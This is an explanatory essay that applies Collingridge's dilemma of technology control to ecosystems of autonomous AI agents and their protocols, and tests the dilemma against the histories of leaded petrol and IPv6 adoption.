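# The Collingridge dilemma in ecosystems of autonomous AI agents

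## Collingridge's dilemma and what an agent ecosystem is

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in the governance of technology. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, habits and other technologies have developed around it, and changing it takes years and a lot of money. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

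The dilemma is now a common reference in arguments over AI law. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use it to defend the European Union's AI Act, arguing that if rules come late, AI systems will already be embedded in institutions. The same question arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with limited human direction. Since late 2024, companies have published shared rules for how agents reach tools, send each other messages and pay for things, and agents belonging to different parties have begun to affect one another. By Collingridge's reasoning, these rules should be easy to change but hard to judge because they are new.

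### The two horns

Collingridge writes on page 19 of the book that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible". Early on, when people could still control it, they know too little about the harm it may do to "warrant controlling its development". Once the harm is plain to see, control is "costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recasts this as a formal dilemma. Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react to them as they appear. Early predictions are unreliable, and by the time the consequences appear, the technology has become rigid. Collingridge called these problems the prediction horn and the control horn, and illustrated both with the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead additives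 in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Today these effects are plain, but the system is very hard to change.

The prediction horn requires only that people lack evidence early on that is strong enough to "warrant", in Collingridge's word, restricting the technology, or to show them which restriction to choose. Some people may still suspect a harm at that stage, so finding an early warning in the archives does not by itself refute him. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, remark that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

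The control horn depends on entrenchment. In entrenchment, other technologies, firms and habits adjust to a technology, so changing it means changing them too. For example, a city that has spread out along its roads cannot give up cars without moving its shops and houses.

### Why better forecasts would not be enough

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the dilemma. In Bayesian decision theory, the main method he had in mind, the decision maker lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies each outcome's probability by its gain or loss, and picks the action with the best total. Smithson points out in *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes* that this kind of reasoning assumes the list of outcomes is complete. Economists distinguish risk, where every outcome can be given a probability, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are vague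 or unknown, but both concepts rely on the same assumption.

Collingridge was concerned with ignorance, where the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. An analyst in 1908 could have estimated the odds of car collisions but would not have listed poisonous exhaust. The probabilities of the listed outcomes would already have added up to one, leaving none for exhaust, and better data on collisions would not have helped.

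Collingridge based this on a view he took from the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can prove a decision right in advance and the rational course is to look for one's errors. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his opposition to the "justificationist" model, in which a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. That model pressures experts to play down what they do not know. A mistaken forecast can also look correct because people act on it, as in what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume high growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers then use more energy because supply is plentiful, and the forecast looks sound.

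If errors are unavoidable, decisions should be easy to correct. Collingridge called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake in it and remove the damage quickly and at low cost. (In AI safety, the word instead describes a model that accepts correction.) He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the control cost. He recommended low fixed costs where nobody knows the control cost in advance, many small units instead of a few large ones, and constant monitoring of a decision's effects. He also wanted several technical options kept open so that nobody relied on just one. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He admitted that flexibility is expensive, partly because small units give up economies of scale.

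### A worked decision

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between the two horns of the dilemma. Suppose the maintainers of a technology can make a fix today at a cost of 1. A fix will prove necessary with probability *p*, and the fix they choose today is the right one with probability *q*. If they wait and a fix proves necessary, they suffer a harm *h* and then pay *C* for the late change.

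Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × (*h* + *C*). Acting early costs 1 for certain. If the need is real but the fix is wrong, which happens with probability *p* × (1 − *q*), the harm and the late change still follow, so the expected cost of acting early is 1 + *p* × (1 − *q*) × (*h* + *C*). Taking one from the other, acting early pays when

*p* × *q* × (*h* + *C*) > 1.

Let *p* = 0.1, *h* = 2 and *q* = 1. If late change is easy, with *C* = 3, the left side is 0.5 and the maintainers should wait. If entrenchment will raise *C* to 20, the left side is 2.2 and they should act now, even though there is a 90% chance that nobody will need the fix. But if they are unsure what to do, and *q* is only 0.4, the left side falls to 0.88 with *C* still at 20, and waiting is better again. A high *C* does not by itself justify early action, because the maintainers can be unsure both whether there is a problem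 and how to fix it.

Corrigibility lowers *C* instead. Suppose a design feature, such as a way for old and new versions to run side by side, reduced *C* from 20 to 3. When *q* = 0.4, the maintainers wait with or without the feature, but it reduces their expected cost from 2.2 to 0.5, so it is worth up to 1.7 to them. Collingridge's advice is attractive because this value does not depend on *q*, so the maintainers do not need to know which fix the future will call for.

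Collingridge would still have distrusted the calculation, because under ignorance nobody can estimate *p* or *h* for a harm that hasn't been identified. The example also favors early action by assuming that a wrong fix wastes only the money spent on it, when a bad early standard can also become entrenched.

### Croy's objection

The figure of 1.7 depends on *p*. If *p* is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same feature is worth at most 0.17. Croy's criticism starts from this kind of dependence. Applying Collingridge's principle requires predictions that Collingridge says are unavailable. No developer can spend everything on finding and correcting errors, so somebody has to decide how much to spend on corrigibility. That decision requires estimates of what monitoring will cost, how much damage errors will do and how long correction will take. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the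 air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either.

Collingridge gave a partial answer in a later book, *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he held that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that people build technology to reach some goal, not for the sake of flexibility. Errors may turn out to be rare or trivial, and when the problem is pressing (his examples include the search for a cure for AIDS), a less flexible route can be reasonable. He is also unconvinced by the advice to keep options open, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and the total stays practically infinite. He argues that only the number of desirable options matters, and that recognising those takes foresight.

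This seems right as a criticism of corrigibility as a universal rule. The criticism is weaker where two designs cost about the same and one is easier to reverse, because any positive value of *p* is then enough to favor the reversible one. Croy's modest remedy is for developers to include some corrigible options among the several they pursue, and to narrow the range as they learn. This requires less accurate prediction than choosing the single best path. He also denies that the two horns cover every case. People in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of electric cars than people in 1908 could say about cars, and most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance of their consequences and full hindsight. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, likewise concludes that later experience refutes only the most extreme form of the dilemma.

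Pursuing several options at once has a particular drawback for agents. A communication standard becomes more useful as more people use it, so each user has reason to wait until enough others have adopted it. Three rival standards keep options open, but they also produce agents that cannot communicate with each other.

### What an agent ecosystem consists of

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model inside software that repeatedly plans, acts and observes the outcome. Agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each other does or knows, for example by sending a direct message or editing the same file. An agent ecosystem is larger and consists of many agents, run by different parties, that affect one another through shared protocols,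 services and markets. A protocol is a shared set of rules by which separate programs exchange messages.

Models are the bottom layer of such an ecosystem. Many agents may share one model, so a flaw in it can appear in all of them at once. The next layer connects agents to tools. Its best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP defines how an agent finds and calls a database, a file system or another service. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes it as tool-centric, meaning that it covers what an agent can do but not how agents should deal with one another. Other standards, including the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), cover messages between agents. Agents on different platforms use A2A to communicate and hand over tasks.

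Agents that trade also need ways to identify themselves and to pay. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) gives ERC-8004 and x402 as examples. ERC-8004 is a blockchain registry that issues each agent a token pointing to its registration file. x402 is a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that settles in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) adds the Agent Payments Protocol, which developers can use as an extension of A2A and MCP.

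The number of layers depends partly on how one chooses to divide them. *InterSAGE* (2026) mentions one proposal for two new layers on top of the internet's existing ones and another for a stack of six. It also observes that existing standards deal overwhelmingly with how agents find each other, exchange messages and call tools. The parts for tracing an agent or holding its owner to account are less developed, so the ways agents connect may become entrenched before the means to control them exist.

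A single agent looks easy to correct by Collingridge's warning signs, because its operator can change its instructions in an afternoon without rebuilding a factory. The sign that does apply is dependence on specialised infrastructure, but that infrastructure belongs to the ecosystem and is still little used. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely tried to coordinate several agents and that customer-facing agents worked within tight limits. Consumers were bolder. Agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that appeared in January 2026, checked in to flights and dealt with customer-service systems on the open internet.

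### Effects that appear only at scale

Effects are hard to predict while few agents are in use, because some effects of interaction depend on how many agents there are. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents, drawn at random from a population of copies of one model, each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, and each remembers its recent encounters. Nearly all the populations agreed on a word, although no agent had the goal of bringing the whole population to agreement.

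The agents could agree on a word that one agent alone would not choose. A single copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more. Early chance events could decide the outcome in small groups, but they averaged out in large ones, where a slight bias in how the model reacts to its own memory decided the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. These results are limited evidence about real deployments because every agent in a population used the same model, and for the large populations Flint and colleagues sampled from stored response probabilities, a shortcut that they checked against direct runs.

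Size can also hinder coordination. De Marzo and Castellano (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that the majority's pull on each agent weakens as the group grows, until coordination becomes practically unattainable. More capable models could coordinate in much larger groups. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent sees its peers' opinions and picks one of two options with probability *P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1], where *m* is that option's lead over the other as a share of the group and *β* is the strength of the majority's pull. The average opinion settles where *m* = tanh(*βm*), an equation that has a solution other than an even split only when *β* is above 1.

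*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) points out that, under this equation, any number of agents can reach agreement if *β* stays constant above 1. Group size is limited because *β* falls as the list of peers gets longer. The paper attributes this fall to perception: the model's attention spreads thin over a long list, so it responds less to the majority.

Larger groups became more predictable in the naming game but less able to agree when every agent had to read everyone's opinion, probably because the two setups differ in which agents see what information. A developer who tests five agents cannot safely extrapolate to five thousand, and may not know in which direction the estimate is wrong.

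### Nobody owns the whole

Collingridge's argument also assumes that somebody is in a position to act. Liebert and Schmidt list this among the dilemma's assumptions, along with those about time and knowledge, and note that he pictures a controller who steers the technology from outside. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how closely they fit this picture. In some, one organisation governs every agent. In others, several organisations accept a common set of rules. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure where no party has the authority to issue identities, order a shutdown or set rules for everyone.

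Each layer of an open ecosystem has people who can change it. A model developer can retrain its model, a standards body can publish a new version of a protocol, and a company can switch off its own agents, but none of them can make the others follow. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) finds that responsibility is also unclear after something goes wrong, because it could lie with model developers, deployers or platform operators. Reid and colleagues warn that informal habits that develop among agents may also become hard to change once enough agents follow them.

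Divided ownership changes the calculation in the worked example. In that example, one party paid for the early fix and also bore the later costs. Suppose instead that a protocol's maintainers would bear only a quarter of the cost of the harm and the late change, and other people would bear the rest. In the case that came to 2.2, where acting early was clearly right, the maintainers' own figure is 0.55, so they wait. Control can fail even when the problem is known and the fix is cheap, a difficulty that neither horn of the dilemma includes.

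### Four questions for a case

Whether the dilemma holds for a given technology is something to find out case by case, and four questions bring out the answer.

1. When could the problem have been known? A first suspicion and evidence good enough to justify a particular remedy may lie years apart.
2. Who could have changed the system? It may have been one firm, a committee, thousands of separate operators or nobody.
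3. What did the change cost? The bill includes the harm that people suffered while they waited, as well as the money, the time and the software that stopped working.
4. What made that cost rise or fall? Entrenchment pushes it up. If something in the design or the ownership of the system held it down, the control horn is weaker than Collingridge thought.

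## Leaded petrol as a completed case of the dilemma

The history of leaded petrol is long and complete enough to test both horns of the dilemma. Companies began selling it in the United States in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to use it in road vehicles, stopped in July 2021. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead, and American cars alone emitted about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Collingridge knew the subject well. *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979), by one of his doctoral students at Aston, described how engines and refineries had come to depend on the additive.

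### How engines and refineries adjusted to lead

In a petrol engine, a spark ignites a compressed mixture of fuel and air, and a flame spreads smoothly through it. If the mixture farthest from the spark gets too hot, it explodes before the flame arrives. This explosion, called knock, wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock.

In the early 1920s General Motors' new Cadillac engine knocked badly. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to make the additive, according to Needleman and Gee's history for the European Environment Agency, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained it.

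At first lead made up for poor fuel, but engine designers soon began to rely on it. Compressing the fuel-air mixture more gets more work out of each litre of fuel but makes knock more likely. McEvoy estimates that raising the compression ratio from 7:1 to 9.5:1 improved efficiency by about 10% and required about 10 more octane numbers. Lead was the cheapest way to supply them. Designers therefore raised compression, their engines needed higher-octane fuel, and refiners added lead to provide it, which McEvoy describes as a positive feedback loop.

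By the late 1970s most European cars needed 99-octane petrol. Refineries normally produced premium petrol at 93 to 95 octane and added lead to make up the difference. They could have reached 99 without lead, but this took more crude oil and energy, and some lacked the equipment. Lead also let a refinery correct a batch of fuel without changing anything else in its process. The cast-iron seats on which engine valves close had come to depend on lead for protection from wear.

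Removing lead therefore meant changing the fuel, the refineries and the engines. Refiners could build new plant to keep the octane number up, or car makers could lower compression and accept worse fuel economy. McEvoy puts the loss at about 1% of mileage per octane number, so losing the five to seven numbers that lead provided would have cut mileage by 5 to 7%. Car makers could fit tougher valve seats to new engines fairly cheaply, but existing cars would need major servicing. About a third of the permitted lead was enough to protect the valves, so they depended on lead less than it seemed.

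### What people knew in the 1920s

The warnings about leaded petrol came before its first sale, unlike in Collingridge's example of the car in 1908. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. Because lead accumulates in the body, the Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that the company had thought seriously about it but had no experimental data. He expected the average street to be free of detectable lead.

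In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. At least six more died at two other sites. New York State banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the delegates that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. His warning is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 55 years later.

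Ethyl suspended sales while a committee investigated. Control was still easy, since one company supplied the additive and had already stopped selling it. The committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure or wider use might reveal harm, and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. Needleman and Gee write that for the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies of the additive.

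In Collingridge's terms, officials in 1925 faced uncertainty more than ignorance. They knew that leaded petrol might slowly poison the public, but not how likely this was. They also had a possible remedy, because alcohol prevents knock too. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineering meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol, and he praised the fuel there. By April 1925 he and his superior at General Motors were claiming that scientists knew of no alternative to lead.

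Cost was a real objection to alcohol, since Midgley thought making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. But US government tests in 1933 found that a 20% alcohol blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. Nobody published the report, and by the 1960s the industry had largely forgotten the alternatives. In 1979, McEvoy dismissed alcohol additives as impractical.

It is hard to say how much a public research programme begun in 1926 would have found. Lead paint was already poisoning children, which made it harder to trace harm to petrol, and nobody could yet have estimated a small loss of intelligence across a whole population. But researchers could have followed exposed people for decades, and the committee had asked for long-term studies.

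### Robert Kehoe and the control of evidence

Much of the reassuring evidence came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who spoke for the industry at the 1925 conference. He then directed a new laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had founded with $130,000. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics objected that the second group had probably breathed the fumes too. Kehoe looked for unexposed people in a remote Mexican farming village, found lead in them as well, and took this as proof that he was right.

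Kehoe set the threshold for harm at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 ml of blood. By the early 1990s American health officials had set their level of concern at 10. Kehoe also advised a British committee before it concluded in 1930 that leaded petrol posed no risk even to traffic policemen.

The first serious challenge came from the geochemist Clair Patterson, who argued in 1965 that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones. Patterson and his colleagues had found about 600 times as much lead in modern people as in their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe's "unexposed" subjects were contaminated too. The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, and he recommended publication so that critics could demolish it. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

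Collingridge saw a general fault here in the way a few experts come to dominate a field and its research agenda. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem and list it with unequal funding and official secrecy, two other conditions that Collingridge thought hid expert bias. Both were present in this case. When General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines for animal experiments in the 1920s, the bureau had to send draft reports to Ethyl for approval and write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters.

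The case therefore only weakly supports the prediction horn of the dilemma. Officials lacked proof that the additive was harmful, but much of their ignorance was avoidable, because the companies that sold it also controlled the research that might have provided that proof.

### What broke the entrenchment

Regulators began restricting lead in petrol before the science was settled. In 1979 McEvoy reviewed the evidence on low-level exposure and considered most of it barely circumstantial. That same year Herbert Needleman, later co-author of the European history, began to publish results from the milk teeth of thousands of children. Those with more lead in their teeth had average IQ scores four or five points lower. Sutton, in a history for *Chemistry World*, reports that the Lead Industries Association responded by asking Congress to abandon or delay planned legislation. By then the United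 States had been restricting lead for several years, largely because of a different pollution problem.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut exhaust pollutants other than lead. General Motors, which had helped to create leaded petrol but had sold Ethyl in 1962, announced that it would meet the limits with catalytic converters. These clean the exhaust by passing it over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so the company now needed to get rid of leaded petrol.

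In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered that a lead-free grade be on general sale by July 1974, to protect catalytic converters. It separately limited the lead in all petrol on health grounds, to 0.5 grams per US gallon by 1979. EPA medical staff had pressed for the health rule because they feared lead would return if somebody found a lead-tolerant substitute for the platinum in converters. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first. An appeal court restored the rule in 1976, holding that regulation under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm.

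Selling both grades made the change easier. New cars used lead-free petrol from the start, while owners of old cars could keep buying leaded petrol until they replaced their cars. Running old and new side by side also lowered the cost of late change in the worked decision. The phase-out was still slow, and the United States completed it only in 1995.

Two separate concerns led Europe to require the sale of unleaded petrol. A public campaign over children's health pushed the British government to accept lead-free petrol in 1983, while Germany wanted catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol, because exhaust gases were damaging its forests. With Dutch and Danish support, the two countries secured a 1985 directive that required every member state to have unleaded petrol on sale by October 1989. Nigel Haigh, in a contribution to Needleman and Gee's chapter, calls the timing pure chance.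 He also asks what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

Poorer countries took longer. The United Nations Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) counts 117 countries still using leaded petrol in 2002. That year the agency helped launch a partnership that gave technical advice and invested in refinery upgrades, despite resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria stopped in 2021.

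### What removal cost and saved

Forecasts of the cost of the US phase-down had differed more than thirtyfold. The EPA expected it to use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement in the *New York Times* in December 1973 claimed one million. A German review cited in Needleman and Gee's chapter found that the economic cost of Germany's restrictions seemed insignificant, and that vested interests had biased the earlier estimates. The change was slow, as the control horn predicts, but apparently much cheaper than its opponents had claimed.

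The benefits were large. The average blood lead level of American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per 100 ml in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that the resulting gain in intelligence is worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births in the United States. Manufacturers also removed lead from food-can solder and new house paint over this period, so removing it from petrol accounts for only part of the gain.

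UNEP puts the worldwide benefit at more than 1.2 million premature deaths prevented and $2.45 trillion saved each year. Africanews (2021) reported that the dollar figure dates back to 2010. Both numbers must describe the whole phase-out, since most countries had stopped using leaded petrol long before Algeria did. These benefits came too late for many people. Most of the damage to children is permanent, and the lead will remain in soils for centuries.

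### Competition, dogmatism and scale

Genus and Stirling describe three obstacles to control that Collingridge identified besides entrenchment: competition, dogmatism among experts, and the disadvantages of large scale, which include long lead times.

Competition can narrow the options, because rivals concentrate on improving one technology and stop looking for alternatives. General Motors wanted its high-performance engine to catch up with Ford. Rivalry between nations mattered too. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, privately agreed with a colleague that lead had no place in the human body, but he feared that restricting it would endanger America's survival "among the nations". Ethyl also restricted competition from other fuels by withholding its additive from dealers who sold alcohol blends. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1940.

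Kehoe is the clearest example of dogmatism. In 1966, a year after Patterson's paper appeared, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence of safety was better than ever.

Scale mattered mainly at the refineries. In 1975 a committee of the European Parliament declined to support a limit of 0.15 grams of lead per litre because it would require heavy investment and increase petrol consumption. Germany imposed that limit on its own the following year, so these obstacles could be overcome. Refineries could easily change the dose of the additive from one batch to the next, but building refinery plant and replacing cars took a long time.

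### Parson's easier and harder cases

One slow case cannot show that control usually fails. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies brought many technological risks under control over roughly forty years. He divides the cases into six types.

| | Type of risk | Parson's examples | Why control is easier or harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Familiar mechanism of harm, even in a new technology | Pollutants from combustion | Regulators can measure the flow and have suitable rules |
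| Easier | Precaution built into equipment and routines | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Competent organisations run the systems, and few people oppose strict safety |
| Easier | Extreme risks from scientific research | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Research communities are small, and public funders can pause work |
| Harder | Newly identified mechanism of harm | Ozone loss, acid rain | The technology is already in wide use when scientists find the harm |
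| Harder | Harm that depends on social and political responses | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | People's behaviour is hard to predict or police |
| Harder | Weakly defined technology | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | One name covers many activities, so rules can miss their target |

Collingridge treated nuclear power as a leading example of his dilemma. Parson compares the toll of the Chernobyl accident, about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths, with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal plant pollution in 2010 alone. He admits that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain unresolved.

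Parson also accepts that regulation often starts late and catches up, but he counts this as success only if the environment suffers no sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime. Leaded petrol did not meet that condition. He does not classify leaded petrol, but it seems to belong with the newly identified mechanisms, a type that includes substances already known to be dangerous that turn out to cause harm at doses once thought safe.

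Parson calls artificial intelligence a weakly defined technology but does not discuss AI agents, so placing agent ecosystems in his scheme is an inference. They seem closest to his two harder types, one where harm depends on how people respond and one where the technology is poorly defined, because agents have many uses and their effects depend on how firms and other agents respond. The naming-game experiments also suggest a mechanism of harm that tests on single agents would miss. Some agent risks should be easier to control, such as payment fraud, which banks and courts already understand. But an open ecosystem lacks the small number of accountable operators that helped make nuclear power and aviation safe.

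Petrol regulators also had a simple quantity to limit, grams of lead per litre. A rule for agents would first have to define which programs count as agents, and developers might escape a poor definition with small design changes. Parson notes that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

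## Replacing internet protocols, with IPv6 and TLS 1.3 as examples

Nobody can order everyone on the internet to adopt a new protocol in the way that governments could order refiners to take lead out of petrol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards, but each network operator, software maker and website decides whether and when to adopt them. An agent ecosystem has the same kind of divided ownership.

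Two attempts to replace an internet protocol have gone very differently. The IETF published the first specification of Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6) in December 1995, and about half of internet users can use it today. It published version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in August 2018, and Chrome and Firefox supported it by the end of October.

### Why IPv4 needed replacing

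Every packet of data on the internet carries the numerical addresses of its sender and destination. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), which dates from 1981, uses 32-bit addresses. That allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one for each person alive today.

By 1990, engineers could see that internet addresses would run short. The internet was still tiny but doubling in size every year. Mid-sized blocks of addresses would have run out in 1994 if nobody had acted, according to *How we measure* (2025), a post by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry.

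Engineers made IPv4 addresses last longer by letting registries fit the size of each block to the network that needed it. They also introduced network address translation (NAT), in which a router shares one public address among many devices and tracks which reply belongs to which device. The global pool of unused addresses lasted until February 2011, according to Engadget's *The internet needs IPv6 and so does your home network*.

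In 1994, the IETF chose IPv6 as the permanent fix for the shortage of IPv4 addresses. IPv6 lengthens addresses to 128 bits, and APNIC describes it as "just IP, with larger addresses." The IETF revised the specification in 1998 and made it a full standard in 2017.

The prediction half of the dilemma hardly applies to IPv6. Engineers understood the problem while the internet was small, and they had a remedy 15 years before the addresses ran out. But in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, a review for the committee that oversees the IETF's technical direction, Thaler (2017) reports that some advocates predicted exhaustion years too early and exaggerated the security benefits of IPv6. Some people concluded that the protocol itself lacked credibility.

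### Running two protocols together

An IPv4 packet has no room for a 128-bit IPv6 address, so a machine that uses only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv6 address.

Thaler explains that when a new protocol is incompatible with the old one, its designers can choose between a flag day and coexistence. On a flag day everyone changes at once, as the operators of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, did on 1 January 1983. This becomes impossible when too many parties have to take part. The IETF planned for IPv6 to coexist with IPv4. Every machine would run both protocols, an arrangement called dual stack, and once they all had IPv6, operators could retire IPv4.

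When a dual-stack phone opens a website, it looks up the site's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. The most common method, Happy Eyeballs, uses whichever lookup finishes first, after giving IPv6 a head start of about 50 milliseconds. If the website has only IPv4, the phone uses IPv4 without its owner noticing. If one side has only IPv4 and the other only IPv6, a machine between them has to translate or relay the traffic. Companies such as Cloudflare do this for many websites, so visitors can reach a site over IPv6 even if its own server lacks it.

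Dual stack kept everyone connected but gave most companies little reason to adopt IPv6. A company that added IPv6 had to run both protocols because it still needed IPv4 to reach everyone else. Thaler notes that internet providers and websites gained nothing at first because all their customers already had IPv4. Better forms of NAT reduced the incentive further. The oversight committee had foreseen this danger. It asked engineers to treat NAT workarounds as short-term fixes with an exit plan, and warned that general solutions would make people more dependent on the workarounds.

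People and tools had also adjusted to IPv4. Network courses everywhere taught it, and people could get jobs as network administrators without knowing IPv6. In surveys, companies gave lack of training and lack of a business case as main reasons for not moving to IPv6.

South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it, mostly with little effect. Coordination among competitors worked better. A website that turned on IPv6 before its rivals did risked losing visitors with faulty IPv6 connections to them. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, persuaded large websites to turn it on together for one day in June 2011. The test went well enough that some left it on. A year later thousands of websites, including Google, Facebook and Yahoo, turned it on permanently.

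### How far IPv6 has spread

Fewer than 1% of Google's users connected over IPv6 in June 2012. Four years later the share had reached 12%, according to CircleID's *Google's IPv6 Stats Hit 12% on Fourth Anniversary of World IPv6 Launch* (2016). Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026) reports that it first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. Engadget gives just under 51% for 17 October 2026, up from about 33% on the same day in 2020.

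APNIC's own measurements are lower, with a world average of 43.7% on 11 October, according to Bae (2026), reporting for the South Korean news agency Newspim. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to weighting, because APNIC counts each country in proportion to its internet users. China makes a large difference. Google puts IPv6 use there at about 6% and APNIC at 49.8%, but few people in China can reach Google, so Google's figure is a poor measure of use there.

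Measurements of traffic give different figures again. Jacobs reports in *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time* that Cloudflare sees about 40% of traffic on IPv6. In a mailing-list post, *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush objected to the headlines because IPv6's share at a large exchange in Seattle was only about 10%. Exchanges probably undercount IPv6 because large video and content companies keep copies of their files inside internet providers' networks, so much of that traffic never crosses an exchange.

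None of these figures measures how much IPv4 has been retired. The share of Google's users with IPv6 has grown by about three percentage points a year since 2020. At that rate, all of them would have it by the early 2040s, and only then could operators begin the last step of the original plan.

South Korea has spent heavily on moving to IPv6 but has not finished. In 2014 its government estimated that the move would cost the country 821.5 billion won, of which 613.9 billion had been spent by 2013. The three main carriers agreed in 2012 to carry IPv6 across their core networks and exchanges. Bae reports that they still have not connected all their IPv6 networks to one another, and that use of the protocol fell from 31.1% to 29.0% over the past year. Each carrier can build its own network, but connecting the networks requires all three to take part.

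APNIC attributes the slow adoption of IPv6 to sensible decisions by companies with different histories, and does not consider the protocol a failure. Established providers had already paid for IPv4 networks and wanted a return on that investment. Newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, had no old network and found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start.

### Path dependence and its critics

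Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of past events as well as on present costs and benefits. Paul David made the idea famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. Hardly anyone switched to the rival Dvorak layout, even though, by David's account, it was faster and US Navy trials in the 1940s had shown that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days.

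W. Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology's value also rises by *r* with every person who chooses it. Someone who prefers A by an amount *d* will still choose B once B leads by more than *d*/*r* users. If *d* is 5 and *r* is 0.1, a lead of 51 is enough. A chance run of early arrivals who prefer B can create that lead, and from then on everybody chooses B, even if A would have served people better in the long run.

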